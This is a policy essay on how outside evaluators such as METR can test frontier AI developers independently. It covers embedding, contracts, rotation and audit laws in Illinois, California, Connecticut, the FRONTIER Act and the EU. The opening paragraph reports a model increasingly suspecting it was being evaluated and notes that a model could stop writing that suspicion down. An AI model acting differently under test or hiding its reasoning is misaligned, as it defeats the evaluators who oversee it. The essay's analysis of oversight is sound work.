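Developers use some of their strongest models internally and may never release them, so a test tied to a launch would miss those models. Models also change during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 went from voicing a suspicion that it was being evaluated 2% of the time to over 20% during one kind of training. If a model later learned to stop writing down that suspicion, someone who tested only the finished version would see no sign of it.

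Evaluators on site can also learn how a system works in practice. METR described one flaw it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A remote tester mostly gets answers to the questions it thought to ask, while someone in the office may hear an engineer mention a worry they have never raised with management, or notice that a team doesn't follow its own written policy. UN evaluators have this advantage whenever they visit a programme, and it is probably the best argument for embedding evaluators.

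Security is another good argument for embedding evaluators. A remote tester who studies a model's internals often needs credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who steals those credentials may be able to steal the model. An embedded evaluator can use a company laptop in a locked room, much as the European Central Bank's inspectors do at the banks they visit. But people in an office overhear things, so an embedded evaluator is likely to pick up more trade secrets than a remote tester would, and the developer has more reason to worry about where that evaluator will work next.

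Other people may find it hard to check what evaluators learn on site. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Another tester can't repeat a conversation with a worried engineer the way they can repeat an attack on a model, so evaluators should treat what engineers tell them as leads and look for records or tests that confirm it.

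### The case against moving in

SE Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges is right about authority as long as the arrangement depends on Anthropic's own promise. But METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that can disagree publicly is useful even if it can't stop anything. Gyges's argument is more convincing as a warning against comparing METR to a bank regulator, as Amodei did.

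The objection about familiarity is harder to answer. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Embedding adds daily contact, and an evaluator will find it harder to write that a safeguard doesn't work when the person who built it has spent the morning helping to test it. The evaluator may soften the finding without meaning to, because after months of hearing how difficult the problem is, they can start to see a weak safeguard as a reasonable one.

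Kalkar and colleagues are more concerned about who decides what evaluation is for. People increasingly picture evaluators as "embedded" assessors, and they see this as an early sign that industry is capturing the field, because it makes evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal. They would rather have evaluators judge a system where people use it. The same model might draft emails for one customer and screen job applicants for another, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent check. A METR employee could work at Anthropic for a year and still not know whether an employer's screening software rejects good applicants.

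The minimum scope that Charnock and colleagues recommend tends to support this criticism. It covers how developers monitor their internal agents, how they restrict them, and whether their models are aligned. All three areas concern risks from a developer's own use of AI, although Charnock and colleagues call them a starting point. They have good reason to choose these areas, because outsiders can hardly assess such risks without working inside the developer. The criticism is therefore strongest where embedding replaces other kinds of evaluation. In principle, another group can test the hiring software while METR works at Anthropic, but there are few skilled evaluators, and those embedded in a developer can't do other evaluations at the same time.

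### Who controls the calendar and the contract?

Much of an evaluator's independence depends on details that the two sides settle before the work starts, such as the length of the visit. A fixed period is easy to plan, but evaluators may have to stop in the middle of something important. On their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators learned that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. They expanded and revised their report substantially after each return visit, and they could return only because OpenAI invited them. An agreement could instead let the work continue, up to some maximum, until the evaluators have finished certain tests or can answer each question with enough confidence.

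Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because developers change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. Continuous assessment has a mixed effect on independence. A standing team doesn't need a new invitation for each question, and it can see what happens after it takes a finding to senior staff or the board. But it also gets to know its hosts better and has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. A guaranteed term of, say, two years would reduce the second of these problems.

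If evaluators come only when the developer invites them, the developer may invite them when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule avoids this but gives staff time to tidy up. Evaluators could also come after certain events, such as a serious incident or a large increase in a model's abilities, but they would often rely on the developer to report those events. Inspectors in nuclear safeguards and food hygiene make unannounced visits. Unannounced checks are difficult when evaluators must first be vetted and given a laptop, but easy for a team already working inside the developer. The team could pick a week at random and read that week's monitoring logs, provided it didn't have to ask permission first.

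Access rights matter as much as timing. Charnock and colleagues recommend much the same parity between evaluators and employees that Apollo Research proposed. They also recommend a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Individual evaluators should be able to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. They may need protection from their employer because METR, for example, has relationships with developers to protect, and one of its employees might reasonably think it was being too patient with a developer.

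Some security measures can undo these protections. To guard trade secrets, developers may reasonably want to escort evaluators, record what they look at and have a lawyer review their notes. However, an engineer will probably say less in front of an escort, and a developer that reads the notes every week can prepare its reply before the evaluators have reached a conclusion. Escorts could accompany evaluators in sensitive areas but not in interviews, and someone outside the company could keep the notes.

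Publication arrangements range from publishing nothing to publishing a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports, but they also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer suppress the findings as long as the public was told that an assessment had taken place. Such a clause might attract companies that are nervous about publication, but it would also remove the reports that matter most. If a company published five assessments and then blocked the sixth, readers would suspect a problem but wouldn't know whether it was a filter that misses some harmful content or a model that deceives its developer.

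### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Other industries have had inspectors on site for a long time. Charnock and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, keeps a continuous presence at those with more than $500 billion in assets. In American slaughterhouses, nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

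METR's six employees at Anthropic differ from bank examiners mainly in who sent them. A bank examiner is sent by a public authority, which pays the salary and decides on promotions, and the bank can't remove the examiner for writing a harsh report. METR's employees also have an outside employer, which protects their salaries and careers, but they are there because Anthropic invited them, and the work would continue if they left.

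Even inspectors with legal authority can become too friendly with the organizations they inspect. In the US, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Nuclear, banking and auditing rules also rotate inspectors before they get too comfortable. Regulators take the risk seriously enough to make these rules, but the existence of the rules doesn't show how well they work.

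Rotating audit firms did not produce honest audits in Gujarat, but rotating individual evaluators is a different measure. It addresses friendships between evaluators and the developer's staff, which are the danger more specific to embedding, while doing nothing about the tester's dependence on the developer.

Rotating evaluators also leaves them less time for evaluation. If an evaluator needs two months to learn how a developer's systems work, someone who moves on after a year has spent a sixth of that time learning, while someone who stays for two years has spent a twelfth. For a team of six, replacing two people every eight months would be a sensible compromise, because each would stay for two years and four experienced people would always be there to teach the newcomers.

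METR doesn't have enough people to rotate evaluators widely. Placing six each at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would take 24 people, nearly all of the technical staff listed on METR's website, and leave almost nobody to replace them. Where rotation isn't possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who aren't embedded review the findings from time to time. This needs fewer people, and someone who has never met the engineers may notice when a colleague has started making excuses for them. But it works only if the reviewer can see the evidence. A METR employee with only the redacted report could not have properly reviewed the findings from the first Anthropic visit. The contract should let at least one reviewer who isn't embedded read everything on site.

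### What UNDP's evaluators have that METR's lack

UNDP's Independent Evaluation Office has some of the strongest protections in the UN, so it is a demanding comparison for METR's team at Anthropic.

| | UNDP's evaluation office | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | The director serves a single seven-year term, and UNDP must consult its board before a dismissal | Anthropic has promised ongoing access, but the promise is its own |
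| Budget | The board approves the office's budget every two years | Donors fund METR, and developers supply free use of their models |
| Agenda | The office proposes a plan, and the board approves it | Amodei set out the evaluators' general role |
| Reporting line | The office reports to a board of member states | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic decides what to do about them |

METR is more financially independent than the table suggests, because Anthropic can't cut METR's salaries. It is more vulnerable in its reliance on developers for free computing credits. If METR used credits for a year at the rate of its OpenAI investigation, it would need about $17 million worth, nearly a quarter of the $71 million it raised in six months. Ordinary work would cost far less than analysing an incident of that size, but a developer could still hamper an evaluation by limiting the free credits.

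The evaluators' lack of control over the agenda is more serious, because a company can share a lot of data and still keep them from investigating the question that matters. The clearest example is OpenAI's decision to exclude its safeguards from the July investigation. An embedded team should be able to choose at least part of its programme. It might choose most topics jointly with the developer and keep a quarter of its time for anything it thinks important.

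In UNEG's terms, METR's team may have a good deal of behavioural independence but has little organizational independence. Many UN evaluators have been in a similar position and relied on their own standards and on senior managers who protected them. Anthropic's present management seems willing to tolerate criticism, but that might change under a new chief executive or if the company has a bad year.

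Anthropic could give METR a fixed term, guaranteed credits and some control over the agenda in a better contract. It would be harder to give METR a reporting line above management, because no contract with METR can create a body that sits above the company and has no stake in its sales.

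## Can law stand in for a UN governing body?

AI developers and their testers have no common overseer like UNDP's Executive Board, which oversees both the agency's managers and its evaluators. A legislature could create one. Four US states passed laws on independent AI testing between April and September 2026, though Virginia's only commissions a study. The other three mostly either require developers to hire an auditor or set qualifications for auditors. They give testing a firmer legal basis but let the developer choose who does it.

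### Illinois: a yearly audit the developer buys

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to companies that develop the largest models and, with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year.

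Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The company must hire a third party to audit its compliance once a year.

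Unlike METR, which has never had this right, the auditor is legally entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets or security. An auditor who has read 2,000 pages of test results without taking notes will struggle to defend a critical finding if the company disputes it.

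The Illinois Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic. The developer also chooses the auditor, pays it, and can hire a different one next year. Gujarat's pollution audits, which were also compulsory, worked in much the same way before the experiment there. Gujarat certified its auditors, while Illinois asks only for "demonstrated competence". But Illinois improves on Gujarat by making the developer publish the report, since an auditor with a reputation to protect may hesitate to sign a bad one.

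The report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. This is a poor substitute for a UN reporting line because it gives officials no clear right to see evidence withheld from the public.

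The audit also largely checks whether a developer kept its own promises. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that scores above 80% on a biology quiz. The auditor can confirm that the company gave the quiz and respected the limit, but doesn't have to assess whether the quiz can show if the model would help someone make a weapon. The auditor must explain any material deviation it finds and include any recommendations for improvement, but the audit provisions don't require the company to respond to those recommendations.

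The Act also does not require outside testing before release. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new model, including "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. At the recent pace of releases, a developer could launch about six models between audits.

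### California and Connecticut: approving the testers

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies with official approval to assess AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and it must have "no operational or management dependence" on that company. A strict reading would exclude anyone who needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so the agency will have to decide what counts as dependence.

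Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding and governance, but the law doesn't require it to include its assessment results. In a lawsuit against a company over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit done to the recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives companies a reason both to commission audits voluntarily and to look for an auditor who will pass them.

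The second law creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only auditors on the register may sell or conduct a covered audit in California. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's tests of Opus 5.5's capabilities would probably fall outside that definition.

Its rules on personal conflicts are the most detailed in any of these laws and come close to UNEG's Norm 5. Auditors may not assess a system they materially designed or operated for the client. An auditing firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. Norm 5 is stricter on past responsibility, because it sets no 12-month limit, but weaker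 on job-seeking.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. Legislators removed that rule, so an auditor can start negotiating a job with the client the day after signing the report. Applying the ban to all auditors might have driven scarce experts out of the field, but California could have kept it for lead auditors.

The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access. An auditor's employees can report its misconduct to the state, and the auditor may not punish them for doing so.

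Connecticut's House Bill 5222 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), since enacted as *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), sets up a pilot for verifying AI models from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to do the verification. Taking part is voluntary for AI companies, and those that pass can gain support for their defence in civil cases, as Kalkar and colleagues note.

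Applicants must describe their policies on independence and conflicts of interest. They also propose their own definition and measures of acceptable risk, so five organisations could apply five different standards. The department can reject a lax applicant, but a company that wants protection from lawsuits will prefer the most lenient approved organisation. Still, a small pilot with an end date is a fairly low-risk way to find out how much the standards differ.

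These laws may matter more for the rules they lead to. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California had taken a first step towards audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### The FRONTIER Act: a federal licence

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give a federal official authority over both developers and testers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July and lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

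The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two separate checks. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks, on much the same terms as in Illinois. Licensed IVOs would also assess very large developers, those that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Kalkar and colleagues say these assessments would take place every six months.

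An Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for their assessments. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, so a company would have less freedom than in Illinois to write a framework that is easy to meet. IVOs would submit their reports through a secure system, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

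To get a licence, an IVO would have to demonstrate independence from the whole AI industry, and regulations would require it to disclose its funding. This independence requirement is much stricter than requiring no financial interest in one client. It could exclude a consulting firm that earns money by helping customers use AI, and it might raise questions about METR's free tokens. If applied too strictly, it could also exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

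The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. Like the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, this gives the tester a reason not to be lenient. But auditors in Gujarat lost money for inaccurate readings in either direction, whereas the bill has no matching penalty for false alarms. A cautious IVO might therefore protect itself with a long list of recommendations, making it harder to see which ones matter. The penalty may also come too late for anyone to learn much from it, because catastrophes are rare and officials could take years to discover a failure that didn't cause one.

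Under the bill, protection is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the developer persuades the IVO that the benefits are $80 billion, the model could pass with nearly an 8% chance of the same damage. Developers know far more than anyone else about what they plan to sell, and an optimistic forecast is hard to disprove before release.

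The Secretary of Commerce would be able to suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk. A company that violated such an order could face up to $10 million in civil penalties. These powers would give the department real authority over both sides. The department would also be part of an administration with its own views about AI, and the Under Secretary would owe the job to the Secretary.

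This bill doesn't make outside testing a condition of release either, because the assessments would follow a calendar. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a different bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled in 2025, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

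### Europe's Code and the law behind it

The EU already has a rule about outside testing before release. Developers that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to doing their own tests on models that could pose systemic risks, and to having adequately qualified independent external evaluators test them too, with appropriate access. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and good information security, and they must agree to keep commercial secrets. The developer appoints them and sends its own report on the model to the EU's AI Office.

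The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while so few people can do the work, but a company may be able to qualify for it by offering evaluators unattractive terms.

The Code, which developers sign voluntarily, helps them comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer for refusing. The Commission is the nearest existing equivalent to a UN governing body, but unlike such a body, it can bring in its own evaluator when it distrusts the one the developer chose.

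| Instrument | Status | Who chooses the tester? | Must outside testing come before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use by developers that sign it | The developer | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | No, audits are annual |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with IVO criteria due by 2028 and a register by 2029 | Whoever commissions the audit | No |
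| Connecticut pilot | Law, running from October 2027 to March 2031 | A company that takes part, from up to five approved organisations | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in a House committee | The developer, for the annual audit | No, checks follow a calendar |

### A licence is not enough

Official approval can keep out incompetent testers, but it doesn't remove the pressure to please a client. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government had designated these agencies. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. AI developers could shop around in the same way among designated IVOs in California or Connecticut.

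Financial regulation also offers better examples. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, at the firm's expense. An AI regulator with that power could let developers keep hiring their own auditors and order a second review when a report looked too favorable. The prospect of a second review might be enough to make the first auditor more careful.

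For permanent oversight, Kalkar and colleagues draw on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The law requires those companies to fund the Board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget and fees. A similar body for AI could run the pooled fund and assign testers. Kalkar and colleagues think it might be wise to keep this body outside government to protect it from political changes and official salary caps. It would still need a statute, because a purely private body can't make an unwilling developer pay.

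A proposed arbitration authority would issue rulings on access that bind both sides. A company that objected to handing over a document would have to propose an alternative, as online platforms can under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough. The company would also have to document how it had responded to the final findings. The tester would check any fixes, and unresolved problems would stay on the record. This would give AI testing both an appeal against refusals and something like the UN's management response. California, Connecticut and Illinois have not combined these arrangements, and the contracts testers negotiate themselves are unlikely to achieve as much.

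### When should governments do the testing?

A government can also test models itself. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded, so a developer can't punish them by withholding a fee. But they have relied on voluntary agreements to see models before release, so a developer could still respond to an unwelcome finding by denying them access to its next model.

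Government AI institutes also answer to politicians. In February 2025 the British government changed the UK institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Governments are entitled to set priorities for bodies they fund, and concentrating on cyberattacks and weapons is defensible, but a minister who can change an institute's agenda by announcement can also steer it away from an awkward subject. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, an earlier federal draft, from June 2026, would give CAISI a basis in statute. That would make it harder for one secretary to remake the institute.

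In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine systems for auditing risky industries, mostly in the US, to work out which tests a government should do itself. They split an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies only judged the auditors.

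Public bodies tended to do more where four conditions held: an accident could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a company's claims were expensive to check. More concentrated industries also had more public involvement. Where the four conditions were weak, Stein and colleagues thought efficiency mattered more and private auditors could do much of the work under public supervision.

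For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internals. Private firms could handle most checks of governance and security, as well as tests that only require prompting the model. On this view, Illinois is right to have private auditors check whether a company follows its framework, but it should also have a regulator review their work, which it currently lacks. METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research looks more like a job for a public body, because the stakes were high and the evidence was secret.

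The study by Stein and colleagues is a good guide to how other industries divide the work but weaker evidence that the division works. They didn't measure whether the nine systems prevented accidents, and instead assumed that a system works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. An industry may also have public inspectors because of a disaster decades ago and keep them out of habit.

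Staffing is the bigger practical obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff, a figure they call a rough approximation. That is many times METR's technical staff, and governments often pay less than METR does. For the next few years, a public institute would probably do best to run the few most sensitive tests itself and review a sample of the others.

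Kalkar and colleagues warn that an agency that licenses testers should not also test models, because of the conflict of interest. It would be judging its competitors and would have little reason to expose its own mistakes. The two recommendations are compatible if a government keeps its testing institute separate from its licensing office. Under the June federal draft, CAISI would license IVOs, so it would have to hand any testing of its own to someone else.

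Public testers also have a conflict of interest that doesn't come from developers' money. Governments buy AI systems, use them in defence and intelligence, and want their own country's companies to stay ahead. The definitions of catastrophic risk in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An auditor could follow either text faithfully and never examine what happens when a government agency uses a frontier model. UN evaluation has a milder version of this problem when member states want a favourable report on a programme they champion.

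### Who is capturing whom?

Developers have increasingly asked to be regulated. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed legislation for frontier companies that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

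Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In one common version, large companies support expensive requirements because smaller rivals can't afford them. Anthropic has something to gain from a law, since it has already let METR staff in and the law would impose on competitors a burden it has chosen to bear. But a rule can suit a company and still be good. Much depends on who has to comply. The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, which spares nearly every start-up. A version of Amodei's proposals with a similar threshold would be hard to describe as a way to crush small competitors.

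Pritzker has made the opposite accusation. When he signed the Illinois law, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, according to Capitol News Illinois. Companies can gain from blocking a law as well as from writing one, so an accusation of capture alone doesn't show whether a particular requirement is too strict or too weak.

A more specific worry is that developers will decide what testers look for. Kalkar and colleagues object that most of the new laws and bills focus on frontier companies and catastrophic risks, which puts the developers' agenda ahead of more common harms. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected 100,000 applicants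 would fall far short of that threshold.

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use almost the same figures as Anthropic's draft. The company may not have supplied them, because Illinois modelled its law on earlier ones in California and New York, but developers have clearly had a say in the details. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information, partly to meet concerns from Anthropic. Republican senators, an advocacy group and the state's emergency agency had also raised concerns. California's SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on standards for IVOs to include engineers from competing AI companies.

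Testing standards need input from the AI companies' engineers, who know how models fail. UNEG also tells evaluators to consult the managers they evaluate. The danger is that the companies will be the only participants with enough staff to attend every meeting and comment on every draft. California's law also requires AI safety experts in the groups, but doesn't say how many. Paying independent experts and consumer groups for their time would help, as would publishing each participant's comments. Competing companies may also block a rule that one of them proposes for its own convenience.

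As with embedding, the complaint about catastrophic risk is strongest where frontier testing displaces other work. A licensing system could cause this by defining competence so narrowly that nobody qualifies to test hiring software at the employers that use it. Kalkar and colleagues propose separate licences for different categories of evaluation, which would avoid this.

### What legal force would add

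UNEG's members agree to follow its norms, and peer review encourages them to comply, but an agency that falls short faces embarrassment at worst. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5. That maximum is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the smallest to which the audit rule applies, and 0.015% for one that takes in $20 billion. A short delay to a major launch might cost the larger company more. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the larger company could be fined up to $600 million.

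Legal force is most useful for duties that are easy to check. A court can establish whether a developer gave the auditor a document, published a report within 30 days or paid a fee, but it can't easily establish whether an auditor softened a paragraph to keep a client. Gujarat's compulsory audits stayed unreliable until researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. A law that secures access and publication but lets developers choose and pay their auditors would still leave auditors with a reason to please their clients.

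Law also changes more slowly than professional norms. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, and developers will have released many models by then. The Illinois Act leaves methods to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the FRONTIER Act would let officials update requirements by regulation. A field that changes this quickly needs that flexibility, but it means much of a tester's legal protection will depend on standards nobody has written yet.
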